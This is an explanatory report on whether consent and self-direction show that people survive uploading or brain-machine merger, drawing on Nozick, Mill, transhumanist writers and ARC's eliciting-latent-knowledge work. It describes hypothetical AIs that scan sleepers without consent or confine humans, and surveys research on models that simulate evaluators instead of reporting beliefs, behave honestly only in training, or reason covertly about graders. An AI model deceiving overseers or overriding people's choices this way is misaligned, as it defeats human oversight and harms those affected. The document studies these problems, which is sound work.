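# Consent and self-direction as a test of whether transformed humans survived

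## The question and the ideas it rests on

A test of consent and self-direction is one way to judge whether people who have deeply changed their bodies or minds survived the change. If they freely chose the change and kept control of it, then on this view it was acceptable, whatever they became.

Suppose the developers of a powerful AI system give it one standing instruction: humans must survive. Fifty years later there has been no nuclear war or engineered plague, and most people run on computers. Their old bodies are gone, but they remember their childhoods, hold elections and quarrel with their sisters. Has the AI done what its developers asked?

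The AI needs an answer long before the fifty years are up, because what it should do when the first uploading clinic opens depends on whether patients survive the procedure. If the procedure kills the patient and starts a copy, the clinic will gradually kill many people, and the AI's instruction requires it to step in. If the patient survives, closing the clinic means coercing people who had found a way out of ageing, and some of them will die as a result. Leaving the clinic open would be right in this case but terrible in the first. The people who oversee the AI have to decide whether to correct it, and forecasters who put a probability on human extinction have to specify in advance what will count as human.

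### Enhancement, uploading and merger

A transformation is a deep change to a person's body or mind, and its most familiar form is enhancement. This report uses "enhancement" for any change that strengthens a capacity or adds a new one. *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, by the researcher Anders Sandberg, gives a small example of an added capacity. Todd Huffman had a magnet put in a fingertip and found that he could feel the fields around motors and live cables. The philosopher Julian Savulescu and colleagues, quoted in Malík's *Wrestling with the Posthuman* (2022), instead define an enhancement as any biological or psychological change that raises a person's chances of a good life. That definition makes every enhancement good, so it doesn't help someone who is still trying to judge whether a change was good.

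Uploading means running a person's mind on a computer using a detailed record of their brain. Merger means joining a living brain to an AI so closely that the two think as one system.

In late 2026 nobody can do either. Brain implants are medical devices for people with severe impairments. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, has US permission to begin a pivotal trial in patients with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells behind voluntary movement (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). The company has worked with a little over 30 participants. Its implant is still investigational, and it lets people control computers but does not restore movement (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). China has already approved an implant for sale, which compensates for lost hand movement,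 after 32 clinical cases (Fudan University, 2026, *World’s First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China*).

Uploading is further off. The largest brain map so far, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced in September 2026, covers the central nervous system of a male fruit fly. It contains about 166,700 neurons, according to Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026), while a human brain has roughly 86 billion. After hobbyists used the map to "play" video games, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual fly brains are not conscious. Stanford's planned "digital twin" of the human brain is an AI model trained on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Such scans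 are far too coarse to record one person's neurons.

### Judging by result and judging by history

A man has a second-hand bicycle in his shed. He either bought it from the woman next door or took it from her porch at night. Almost everyone thinks that how he got it matters to whether he may keep it, even though nothing about the bicycle or the shed shows which he did.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) built a theory of property on this thought in *Distributive Justice*, a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Under an end-state principle of justice, whether a distribution is just depends only on who ends up with what, while under a historical principle it also depends on how they came to have it. In Nozick's historical theory, a person is entitled to a thing if she acquired it justly when nobody owned it, or got it by a just transfer from someone entitled to it. A distribution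 that arises by just steps from a just starting point is itself just, much as a conclusion that follows by valid steps from true premises is true.

Nozick also saw a limit to the comparison with proof. A conclusion is true if someone could derive it from true premises, even if nobody has. But whether someone owns something depends on what actually happened. A thief does not own what he stole just because his victims could have given it to him as a present.

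Someone who looks only at a result can miss important facts about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* describes three possible distributions of income among three people. A judge who wants the largest total picks the one that adds up to 39, with 4 for the first person, 22 for the second and 13 for the third. The judge then learns that the first person is the second's slave and the third is the overseer. The numbers are the same, but hardly anyone would still call the distribution just.

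Both ways of judging also apply to transformed people. An end-state test judges a transformation by its result, that is, whether the beings on the computers have the right memories, values or biology. A process test judges it by how it came about. Two uploaded populations could be identical even though the people in one chose uploading after years of argument and an AI scanned the people in the other in their sleep. An end-state test must give both the same verdict, but a process test can give them different ones. The thief's excuse fails here too, because the AI did not ask the sleepers, even if it is right that they would have agreed.

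Giving history this much weight creates a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a gang that seizes a coercive apparatus built on years of murder and plunder, then suddenly reforms and uses its power only to protect people's rights. It seems odd to judge that state mainly by its founding. A process test would face the same problem if an AI uploaded people by force and their grandchildren were free and contented. Nozick's theory does include a principle for putting past wrongs right, but he did not work it out.

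Nozick did not work out the rules for just transfer either. An example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen shows why a process test needs them. A rolling pin rolls downhill from one kitchen into another, where the second cook honestly mistakes it for one he had lost. Nobody has done anything unjust, so Cohen thought Nozick would have to say that the pin now belongs to the second cook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a transfer needs more than the absence of injustice, plausibly the informed and voluntary participation of both sides. People could drift into merger in the same way, one software update after another, without anyone forcing or asking them. To count that as their choice, a judge would have to find something they did to choose it.

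### Valid consent, and what self-direction adds

That something is usually consent, and medicine has the most experience with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how medical ethics shifted over the twentieth century from relying on trust in the doctor to putting patients in charge of their own care. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a competent adult can use consent to permit an act that would otherwise violate her rights. For example, a surgeon's cut is an assault if the patient hasn't consented to it.

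Consent is valid when the person has the capacity to decide, has adequate information, and decides voluntarily, without coercion or manipulation. Hawkins and Charland (2008) note in *Decision-Making Capacity* that the law in many Western countries presumes adults have this capacity.

The condition about information leaves open whether the patient understands what she is told. A clinic could give her every known fact about uploading and she could still have no idea what she is agreeing to. The Belmont Report, a 1978 American statement of research ethics quoted in New World Encyclopedia's *Informed consent*, lists comprehension separately from information. The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress likewise separate understanding from disclosure in their seven-part list, which the reference entry *Informed Consent* reproduces. Their list ends with authorisation, so the patient has to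 give the go-ahead rather than just go along with a plan.

All of this fits an operation better than a transformation that takes thirty years. Suppose a woman of forty, fully informed and under no pressure, agrees to a memory implant. The maker updates its software every few months. By seventy, the implant does most of her remembering and a good part of her planning, and it has changed what she cares about. Her consent at forty was valid, but whether she directed what followed depends on whether she could understand what was happening, refuse an update, or change course when she began to have doubts at fifty-five.

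Self-direction is this continuing control over how one changes. It is harder to check than consent, because the evidence is scattered over thirty years instead of recorded in a dated signature, and because the implant is altering the faculties she would use to exercise that control. But if consent were the only test, one good decision at the start would authorize any change that followed.

### Where the idea comes from

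The process view goes back to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that society may use force on an adult only to prevent harm to others, not merely for the adult's own good. He held that individuals are sovereign over their own bodies and minds. He was thinking of things like drinking, religion and unusual ways of living, and he refused to extend the principle to selling oneself into slavery.

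Max More (2003), in *Principles of Extropy*, applied the idea to technologies that change the person. More is a founder of modern transhumanism, which favours using technology to go beyond human limits. Under "self-direction", he holds that each individual should decide in what ways to change or stay the same. He rejects the coercion of "mature, sound minds" except in self-protection, whether the excuse is the good of the whole or the good of the person. An AI that uploaded people by force to protect them from a plague would be using both excuses.

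More's principle also requires the person who chooses to be clear about her own purposes, partly because a clear purpose, More writes, protects her against manipulation and control by others. She may even join a strict community that tells her how to live, as long as she is free to leave.

More also appears to have coined the term morphological freedom. The 1993 definition quoted in The Daily Omnivore's *Morphological Freedom* (2013) describes it as the ability to alter one's bodily form at will, and already lists uploading among the means. Sandberg's *Morphological Freedom* (2013), a chapter that began as a talk in 2001, treats it as a right instead and derives it from the rights to life and to seek happiness. Sandberg argues that people can pursue neither life nor happiness unless they are free to act, and that they are not free to act if others control their bodies. Freedom together with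 a right to one's body gives a right to change that body, and this right extends to the brain because thinking depends on it.

Morphological freedom is a negative right, meaning that others must not force or prevent a change to a person's body, but have no duty to help with one. Sandberg thinks the best argument for it is that it protects people who want to stay as they are. He imagines a health official who wants to save money by curing disabled people, including those whose disability has become part of who they are and who do not want a cure. The official would find this much harder to justify if everyone accepted that a person controls changes to her own body.

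Sandberg later added an argument that does not depend on rights. Nobody can know what a change will do until someone tries it, and others benefit from the results. He calls this a literal case of Mill's "experiments in living".

Both writers are most convincing about a sane, informed adult who wants something done to her own body. Sandberg openly limits himself to that case, setting aside mental illness, beings who are not yet persons, and deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems. To the worry that this leaves out too much, he replies that every ethical system has messy borderlands. That is fair for a theory of tattoos and implants, but in a world where most people have had their minds rebuilt, changes to motivation may be the ordinary case, and the theory would then exclude most of what people do to themselves. His later chapter offers one limit. If the right rests on autonomy,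 the capacity to govern oneself, it cannot cover changes that undermine autonomy. Malík points out that transhumanists know some enhanced states would leave people more docile and easier to control, and complains that they give little guidance on how to avoid them.

### Four questions about the same change

Mill, More and Sandberg were asking what people may do to themselves and what others may do to them. The AI in the opening case had a different instruction. At least four questions come up about any transformation, and an answer to one can easily pass for an answer to another:

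- Was the change permitted, or did it wrong someone?
- Was it good for the person, or for the world?
- Did this person survive it?
- Did humanity survive it?

Whether a change is permissible and whether it is good are separate questions. An adult who understands the risks can freely choose an enhancement that makes him miserable without anyone wronging him. Sandberg's health official might improve a patient's life by forcing a cure on her and still wrong her.

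Survival is harder to separate from consent, because it seems strange to consent to a change and then not be there afterwards. Mark Walker (2008), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection*, takes the problem from Aristotle, who doubted that one can wish for a friend to become a god, since the friend would no longer exist to enjoy it. In the first person, the worry is that if I do not survive becoming a posthuman (a being with abilities far beyond the human range), I can have consented only to my own death and the use of my matter to make somebody else, who never agreed to anything. My right to change myself covers only changes I survive, so it cannot justify this one.

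Walker thinks the objection can be answered, at least for some changes. A child survives the enormous changes of growing up because they are slow, and a person who added neurons a few at a time might survive in the same way. He imagines a patient with a flesh-eating disease. Doctors replace the patient's legs, then his organs and finally his neurons with artificial parts that do the same work, and his friends never notice a break. If the patient survives because the changes are slow, the argument gives little support to the idea that a person would survive being uploaded from a single scan.

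When someone sells a bicycle, the buyer and seller both still exist afterwards, whereas a transformation changes the owner. Nozick had a separate theory of personal identity, the "closest continuer" theory, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick (1938—2002)* lists apart from his political work. Roughly, a later person is you if he continues you closely enough and nobody else continues you more closely. The theory does not consider whether he acquired his property honestly.

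Whether humanity survives is a separate question from whether individual people do. Everyone alive in 1850 is dead, but humanity is still here because they had children and passed on a way of life. The reverse may also be possible. A few thousand uploads might each be the same person as before, under whichever theory of identity one prefers, and still be the last remnant of a humanity that had otherwise ended. The developers asked their AI about humanity's survival. A signed consent form bears most directly on whether a clinic wronged its patient, and drawing a conclusion about humanity's survival from it requires much more argument.

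## Judging by history instead of by a definition of human

Forecasters already use a working definition of human to settle bets on human extinction. About 1,800 people have answered *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, a question posted by the user jzima (2017) on the forecasting site Metaculus. Their combined forecast is a 1% chance.

Under the Metaculus rule, a living creature is human if it descends from the humans of about the year 2000 through an unbroken chain of live births, or if it could have viable children with them. AIs and uploads don't count, and neither does a genetically engineered species raised in artificial wombs. One living human anywhere in the observable universe is enough to settle the question as "no".

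This rule works well in 2026, because everyone alive today is clearly human. It is much less useful once people can be transformed. Suppose people argue about uploading for forty years. A few try it and report back, and over the next century the rest follow one at a time. Eventually the last biological human, who always refused, dies. Under the rule, her death makes humanity extinct, even though her uploaded grandchildren were talking to her from a screen by the bed.

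Under the rule, humanity would still have survived if an AI killed almost everyone and kept two hundred people in a sealed enclosure, where it fed them, bred them and decided what they would believe.

A rule for settling a bet only has to be clear, so neither verdict is a fault in the bet. But if an AI used the same rule to interpret its instruction to keep humanity alive, it would have a reason to close the clinics and build the enclosure.

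Changing the definition of human doesn't help much. Some writers on extinction count posthumans and uploads as part of the human lineage. The grandchildren then count as human, but so do people whom an AI scanned in their sleep, and the captives still count. Some forecasters use a narrower definition and stop counting a person as human once she has a brain implant she cannot live without, so whether a patient is human depends on whether she would survive the implant losing power.

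In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves objects to tying catastrophe to the end of the species. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only early extinction can count as a catastrophe. If *Homo sapiens* evolved into a different species, the disappearance of the old one would not be what mattered.

The Metaculus rule depends partly on history, since nobody can tell by looking at a creature whether it descends from a chain of live births. But the only history it considers is who gave birth to whom, and the captives in the enclosure meet that requirement. A process test can keep the chain leading back to ordinary people but link it by choices instead of births.

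### Tracing causes back to before the AI acted

The most detailed version of this idea is in the appendices of *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety. The report is mainly about how to train an AI to reveal what it knows.

Christiano and colleagues' main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the owner chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good. Some of these sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and leave the camera filming a picture of a diamond. The owner sees the same video either way. But the AI could not have predicted the video so well unless something inside it represented the picture, and the owner would like to get that information from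 it. They call this problem "eliciting latent knowledge".

Christiano and colleagues care about this because of people, not diamonds. Suppose the AI predicts a future in which the cameras show happy humans. The cameras may be working and pointed at ordinary people, or they may be pointed at a film, actors, machines in human shape, or the original people with tiny computers running some of their neurons. An ordinary person keeps looking like herself without anyone's help. In all the other cases someone has worked to produce the resemblance, and Christiano and colleagues want the AI to reveal that.

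This gives Christiano and colleagues an unusual approach to the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about a ship whose crew replaces every plank over the years. Philosophers ask whether it is still the same ship. Christiano and colleagues care less about that than about why it looks the same, which is that the crew chose new planks to match the old ones. They make the same point with a chair. If someone swaps a woman's chair for an identical one between 7:05 and 7:06, it is wrong to tell her that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. That explanation is just as wrong if someone replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time.

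Their strawberry example traces history further back. Someone asks an AI for a strawberry on a plate, and the AI may have assembled it from atoms. Nobody has a list of the atomic patterns that count as a strawberry, so asking whether it is really one may not get a clear answer. She can instead ask where it came from. If it grew on a strawberry plant, she can ask where the plant came from, since the AI might have built that too. The plant grew from a seed, and the seed came from an earlier plant. If all goes well, the answers lead back to a plant that was growing before the AI did anything strange, and that nobody doubts was a strawberry plant. If the AI assembled the fruit, the answers stop at something like "this happened for reasons beyond you", and she knows it is not the kind of strawberry she wanted.

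A judge who applies the method to people does not need a definition of human that covers every mind of the next thousand years. She only has to recognise humans as they were before the AI acted, for which the Metaculus rule works well, and then trace cause and effect forward from there.

Causes alone don't separate a volunteer from a victim, though. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the 2021 report, turns the idea into a test of whether something is happening for the normal reason. A diamond normally looks the same in two frames of video because its atoms stayed where they were. If a robber swaps it between frames for an atom-for-atom replica, the picture is the same because someone copied the original, so the replica fails the test. An upload talks like the patient because engineers made it to, so it would fail too, whether the patient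 begged for the procedure or the AI scanned him in his sleep.

This is reasonable for the purpose Christiano and colleagues had in mind. They expect that if the world is going well, nobody will need to judge unclear cases, and that once it is ambiguous whether humans are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. That ambiguity is a sensible warning sign for an AI that has to keep people safe in the short term. But using it to judge a century of voluntary uploading assumes the answer, because people who disagree about uploading disagree about whether the uploads are alive. Causal tracing can find departures from ordinary life, but a judge also needs a way to decide which departures are acceptable. Christiano and colleagues would leave that decision to the people concerned, about a day at a time.

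### The delegation chain

Their reason for working in such small steps is that nobody today can say which actions will look good in three hundred years, whereas most people can say whether tomorrow went well. Call the person who is alive today H0. In simplified form, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The AI considers many actions and predicts the world that each would lead to. Most of these worlds contain a version of H0 as she will be in 24 hours.
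2. H0 compares these versions by asking the AI about them. In one world the AI locked her door and she had dinner. In another it didn't, and she missed a meal. She prefers the one who ate. She does not try to work out the long-run effects of a locked door, and decides only whose judgement she wants to rely on next. That person is H1.
3. H1 chooses H2 in the same way. H1 is in the future, so the AI has to predict what she would say.
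4. H2 chooses H3, and so on for a very long time. If the chain goes well, each delegate understands a little more than the one before, and the later ones can judge things that H0 had no concepts for.
5. The AI predicts how much the last delegate, Hlimit, would like each action that is open to it now, and takes the one she would like best.

By default, people choose their own near-future selves, because they trust someone who closely resembles them. But H0 may choose somebody else if she is about to die or thinks another person is wiser, and she may choose a machine. She may also want to think for longer before handing over to anyone. A footnote extends the idea from one person to a group of friends, a firm or a neighbourhood.

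Christiano and colleagues present this as a sketch and list several complications. Because the future is uncertain, H0 chooses among probability distributions over successors, and someone has to decide how to combine the opinions of the different people in a distribution. A later delegate may also find that her AI cannot get her any food and wish the AI had acted differently a year earlier. The AI needs to take that complaint into account before it arises.

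They also list four assumptions:

- It is fairly easy to keep humans safe and reasonably happy while the AI gathers resources and influence for them.
- People are content with a future in which AI systems look after the basics and mostly wait for humans to work out what else they want.
- The AI can do basic reasoning about what humans want and what they will say later.
- The humans in the chain are basically reasonable, and can reason about their situation at least as well as the report does.

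The fourth would exclude quite a few people, since the report is long, technical and partly in code. The first two matter more for transformation. If people have to merge with machines to keep their jobs or defend their country, the AI is not waiting for them to decide. The authors see this danger, and their main priority is that people who change slowly can stay competitive and relevant.

The chain also relies on predictions, because the AI acts today on what H1, H2 and the rest would say before any of them has said it. That resembles the excuse of Nozick's thief, that his victims could have given him their goods. Planning requires such predictions. Anyone who buys a train ticket, for example, is guessing what she will want on the day. But someone judging afterward whether a transformation was acceptable can be stricter, and require that each person actually chose the next one after getting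 true answers to her questions.

In this stricter form, the chain becomes a process test that works like a recursive definition. The members are everyone alive before the AI acted, anyone a member knowingly chose as a successor, and nobody else.

### An implant, an expanded memory and an upload

Ruth is 68, taught the piano for most of her life, and has begun to forget people's names. She was alive long before any AI acted on her, so nobody doubts that she belongs at the start of a chain.

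A clinic offers Ruth an implant that helps her brain store new memories. She asks the AI about two versions of herself, one who has had the operation and one who hasn't. She wants to know whether the first is in pain, recognises her brother and still likes Schubert. She also asks why this Ruth can recall names again, and the AI tells her that the implant strengthens a signal from her own cells. Ruth prefers the version with the implant, who becomes H1. The effects would take months to appear, so this step stands for about a hundred daily ones.

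Two years later H1 considers an expanded memory, a store outside her head that records what she hears and supplies it when she tries to remember. Christiano and colleagues describe a case that fits her situation. Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris". Normally he says it because he learned it at some point. If someone has hollowed out that part of his brain, and a tiny machine works out the answer and moves his neurons to say it, then "he learned it in school" is false. But if Bob picks 7 as a random number because a machine nudged him, they would accept "randomness" as the answer, because nobody had a better account of why people pick 7 in the first place.

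After the second operation, many of Ruth's answers would come from the store, and an honest AI has to tell her so. She may not mind this for capital cities, which people look up all the time, but she may care more about her 1998 quarrel with her brother, because what the store supplies will affect who she thinks was in the wrong. Suppose she hears all this and still chooses H2, the woman with the expanded memory.

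At 80, H2 has a failing heart and wants to upload. The change does not divide into small steps. On Monday she is a brain with a memory store attached, and on Tuesday she is a program. The AI can tell her whether the program will remember her pupils and worry about her brother, but it may have no good answer if she asks whether the program will be her.

Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease. Suppose an AI that knows about viruses is talking to someone who believes in miasma. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the AI can reasonably say that miasma was there, but if someone poisoned the guests one by one, it should say that there was none. "Miasma" refers to something real in ordinary cases, but the concept is too limited to settle unusual ones, however honest the AI is. H2's idea of "me" may have the same weakness.

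The chain can continue without an answer. H2 only has to prefer the upload's judgement to that of anyone else she could choose, just as she might choose a niece to hold her power of attorney. If she does, the upload is H3, a successor Ruth reached by her own choices, but it doesn't follow that Ruth is still alive.

Her neighbour never asked for anything, and the AI scanned him one night because it predicted that he would approve. His upload exists because the AI decided to make it, and he made no choice that led to it. He therefore fails the test and she passes, no matter how similar the two programs are.

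### What the method still presupposes

The first link needs a set of people whom nobody chose, and identifying them requires a definition of human. Today almost any definition will do. The cut-off date is harder to set, because the method starts from a time before the AI did anything strange. If AI systems have been shaping people's opinions for ten years by that date, the first delegates are partly the product of those systems. The method also needs a rule for who speaks for whom, because if a firm can be H0, its directors might choose successors for the staff.

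At every later link, a judge has to know who made the choice. H2's "yes" to uploading came from a system that was part brain and part memory store. If the store produced that answer, the store chose H3. To rule this out, the judge has to decide which parts of the system are Ruth, which is a small-scale end-state question.

The problem gets worse if the clinic runs two programs from one scan, because both have an equal claim to be H3 and they may choose different successors. A probability distribution over delegates can represent uncertainty about which future will happen, but it can't settle a dispute between two people who both exist.

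So the process test still needs definitions, but it replaces one large judgement about what humanity is with many small judgements about who someone is. This helps as long as the steps are small. Ruth's brother, for example, can tell whether the woman who comes home from hospital on Thursday is his sister. It helps least with uploading, because everything changes in one day.

### When every step is fine and the end is not

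Suppose the uploaded Ruth keeps choosing a successor every day for fifty years, each a little more efficient than the last. The final successor finds human company tedious and has deleted Ruth's affection for her brother's family because it wasted time. Ruth at 68 would be horrified, even though no version of her ever objected to the one that came next.

H0 may trust H1, and H1 may trust H2, without H0 trusting H2. Trust differs in this way from justice in Nozick's theory of property, where any number of just steps from a just start gives a just result. Small losses also add up. If each day's delegate kept 99.99% of what the previous one cared about, no one would notice the daily change, but only about 16% would be left after fifty years. That figure assumes that the losses never reverse, and real people do sometimes go back to what they used to love. But a judgement about the next 24 hours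 is a poor way to detect a slow slide in one direction.

Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors could send the process off the rails. They call this a reasonable and essentially inevitable risk, and reply that ordinary life carries the same one. They compare it to a bucket brigade, in which people pass water along a line towards a fire. A woman of 20 makes choices that shape who she will be at 21, the 21-year-old does the same, and nobody can ask the 60-year-old in advance. People can be as cautious about growth with AI as they were without it. They say it is not at all clear that the process ends somewhere good, but they think the question is basically the same without AI.

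Much of this is right. A young punk might be appalled to learn that he will become a contented tax accountant, but that doesn't make the change a catastrophe, and the accountant may know things the punk didn't. If H0 could veto anything that would shock her, nobody in the chain could learn anything unwelcome. Her horror is only a reason to look more closely at what happened along the way.

The comparison is weaker for people who can rebuild their own minds. A person can drift only so far when brains change slowly, life ends after about eighty years, and each child starts with roughly the same human nature as its great-grandparents. An uploaded person may have none of these limits. The delegation chain also differs from ordinary life because its AI acts today on the predicted opinion of the last delegate, whereas what a woman will think at 60 has no effect on what happens to her at 20.

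The report contains a case that counts against its reply. People are adapted to air of a certain composition and pressure. If someone changed it slightly, people might feel well and yet go mad over the years, too gradually for anyone comparing one day with the next to notice. This could happen without anyone intending it, unlike deliberate manipulation, for which the report has a separate proposal. The report recommends keeping people, where possible, in the conditions they are adapted to, and changing things slowly. Uploading changes nearly every condition at once. A delegate who took this advice seriously might accept the implant, hesitate over the memory store and refuse the upload.

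A judge could also add a longer check, requiring each delegate to be acceptable both to the person she was the day before and to the person she was ten years earlier. That would catch many gradual changes for the worse, but it would also block some real growth, since plenty of people at 30 would reject what they believe at 40. The younger person would also have to rely on the AI for an honest account of the ten years she had not yet lived through.

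### Whether the AI will answer honestly

Every link in the chain depends on what the AI told the person who was choosing. If it lied to H1 about the memory store, she may have chosen a successor she would otherwise have refused. Every later endorsement comes from that successor's line, so one early lie can undermine the whole chain.

The 2021 report explains why it is hard to train an AI to answer honestly. Developers can reward correct answers only where they can check them, and two different systems would earn the same reward there. One is a direct translator, which puts the AI's picture of the world into human terms. The other is a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would reach from the visible evidence. The two give the same answers wherever that person would be right. If H2's memory store were making her decisions without her knowing, the direct translator would tell her,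 but the human simulator would say she seems fine, because a careful observer would think so.

The authors hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of the difficulty. It defines a truthful answer as one that matches the world and an honest answer as one that matches the AI's beliefs. An answer y to a question about Y is honest if, in the AI's own model of the world, Pr(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the AI observes) for every other possible value ŷ.

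Friedl and colleagues proved that rewarding an AI for true answers can fail to make it honest, even with perfect feedback. The approach seems promising because, under suitable conditions, an AI with enough capability and information gives honest answers exactly when it gives truthful ones. But it can fail when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make one in some situation that training left out, and the training method does not favor any system over others that perform equally well in training. Training may then produce a system that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of reporting its own beliefs.

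One example is an AI that learns from an engineer to judge whether code is correct. Even if all the engineer's labels are right, the AI may learn to predict the engineer, and it will then approve code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. If the engineer's labels contain mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system the training produces will simulate the engineer.

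The theorem applies to training that looks only at behaviour, so feedback based on an AI's internal workings might avoid it, and the authors suggest that others try this. They also assume that the AI and the humans share a list of variables, so that every question refers to something in the AI's model. That assumption is safe enough for questions about a diamond, but much less safe for "did H2 choose this herself?", which may not correspond to anything in the model.

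Researchers have become fairly good at finding facts that models contain but do not state. The method in *MechELK* (2026) identified hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a language model's answer was wrong or evasive. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports tests on models that withhold facts about censored subjects. One technique raised the honesty score of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 from 15 to 83 out of 100 and cut the share of responses containing lies from about 38% to 6%.

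Catching a particular lie is harder. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked models whether they had just lied and read their internal activity as they answered. On one set of tests, this method had a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 across models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing would score 0.5. Suppose Ruth relied on one crucial answer at each of her three steps, and each answer was as likely to be a lie as not. If its errors were independent, a detector this accurate would classify all three answers correctly about 55% of the time.

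Developers now use some tools of this kind before they release a model. In a natural language autoencoder, one part describes a model's internal activity in words, and a second part reconstructs the activity from the description. Researchers train the two parts together to make the reconstruction accurate. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors used such an autoencoder during the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and found the model apparently reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. A judge in Ruth's case would want to know whether the AI advising her had similar unstated reasoning.

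The descriptions can mislead, however. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier findings that tools which put a model's activity into words often report their own knowledge instead of the examined model's. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (2026) also reports that activation oracles, models that answer questions about another model's internal activity, do not reliably indicate how confident an auditor should be in their answers.

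Other researchers are trying to train models to be honest. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes giving a model a second persona that can draw on the model's internal states and report the model's knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality and then, in use, asking for the answer that would satisfy an ideal one. This might bring out knowledge the model would otherwise not report, but it depends on the model having learned what would satisfy an ideal evaluator from training with only imperfect ones.

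The Alignment Research Center has kept its focus on causes. Its plan was to explain why a model normally predicts, say, a diamond on camera, and then check whether the same explanation covers a new case. The center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* confirms that the real aim is to tell when humans are safe and happy, and when they only appear to be because sensors were tampered with or an AI is lying. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tests detectors based on this idea on models deliberately made to behave oddly. The detectors worked well on only some tasks.

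Christiano returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. The plan depends on explanations of a network's behaviour being not much harder to find than the behaviour was to train, which he thinks is less likely than not. One of the failures he hopes to predict is a model that tells the truth only when its situation looks like training. The center is running a contest to improve its methods for estimating the outputs of random neural networks. Anthropic still lists eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

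A judge in 2026 can therefore gather useful evidence about whether an AI is honest, but she cannot assume that it is. How much this matters depends on the step. Ruth's family can check many of the AI's claims about the implant by having lunch with her. They can check fewer of its claims about the memory store, because if the store supplied her opinions, it might use her usual words. When she uploads, talking to the program shows only that it talks like Ruth, and a human simulator could have told them that.

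## What consent shows about survival and what it does not

If the AI answered all of Ruth's questions honestly and she signed the clinic's form with a clear head, the clinic probably did her no wrong. But her consent doesn't show that she is still alive, because people can consent to die.

Valid consent doesn't guarantee survival, and people can survive without it. A man with failing lungs may ask his doctors to switch off his ventilator. If he has the capacity to decide, understands what the ventilator does and is under no pressure, his consent is valid, but he still dies. By contrast, a lifeguard can save an unconscious swimmer who never consented to being rescued.

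### Four uploads

The difference between consent and survival is harder to see with an upload than with a hospital patient, because something is still talking after the upload. The table below shows the possible combinations of whether the person agreed to be uploaded and whether her mind survived.

| | Mind preserved | No conscious mind left |
|---|---|---|
| Consented | Ruth asks for the upload and wakes up as a program. | Ruth asks for the upload. The program talks like her but has no experiences at all. |
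| Did not consent | The AI scans Ruth's neighbour in his sleep, and he wakes up as a program. | The AI scans the neighbour in his sleep. The program talks like him but has no experiences at all. |

A process test sorts the cases by row and an end-state test by column. Both give the same result for Ruth's successful upload and the neighbour's failed one. In the other two cases, a judge who used consent to decide who was alive would be wrong. If she counted Ruth as a survivor after the failed upload, she would let the clinic go on killing willing customers. The uploaded neighbour is awake, angry and asking for a lawyer, but if she counted him as dead, she would have no reason to stop someone from deleting him.

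Ruth could give valid consent and still not survive, just as a patient who hears about the risks of an operation can give valid consent and then die on the table. She is in that patient's position if the clinic truthfully told her that nobody knows whether the program will be conscious, and she accepted that risk. A defender of the consent test might say that the top right-hand box is still empty, because Ruth agreed to wake up as a program, not to die, and so her consent is valid only if she survives. But a judge would then have to find out whether Ruth survived before deciding whether her consent was valid, so the consent would give the judge no new evidence of her survival.

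### Schneider's warning

An example from the American philosopher Susan Schneider (2019) illustrates how a willing customer could end up in that box. In *Should You Merge With A.I.?*, an essay written as if from the future, she imagines a Manhattan shop that sells brain chips. The shop's most ambitious product, Merge, moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years.

Microchips may be the wrong material for consciousness. If so, each replacement may dim the customer's experience until none is left. She can't easily avoid this by replacing only the parts of her brain that work unconsciously, because she would most want to speed up attention and working memory, which are slow and handle only about four items at a time. Neuroscientists suspect that these help to produce consciousness.

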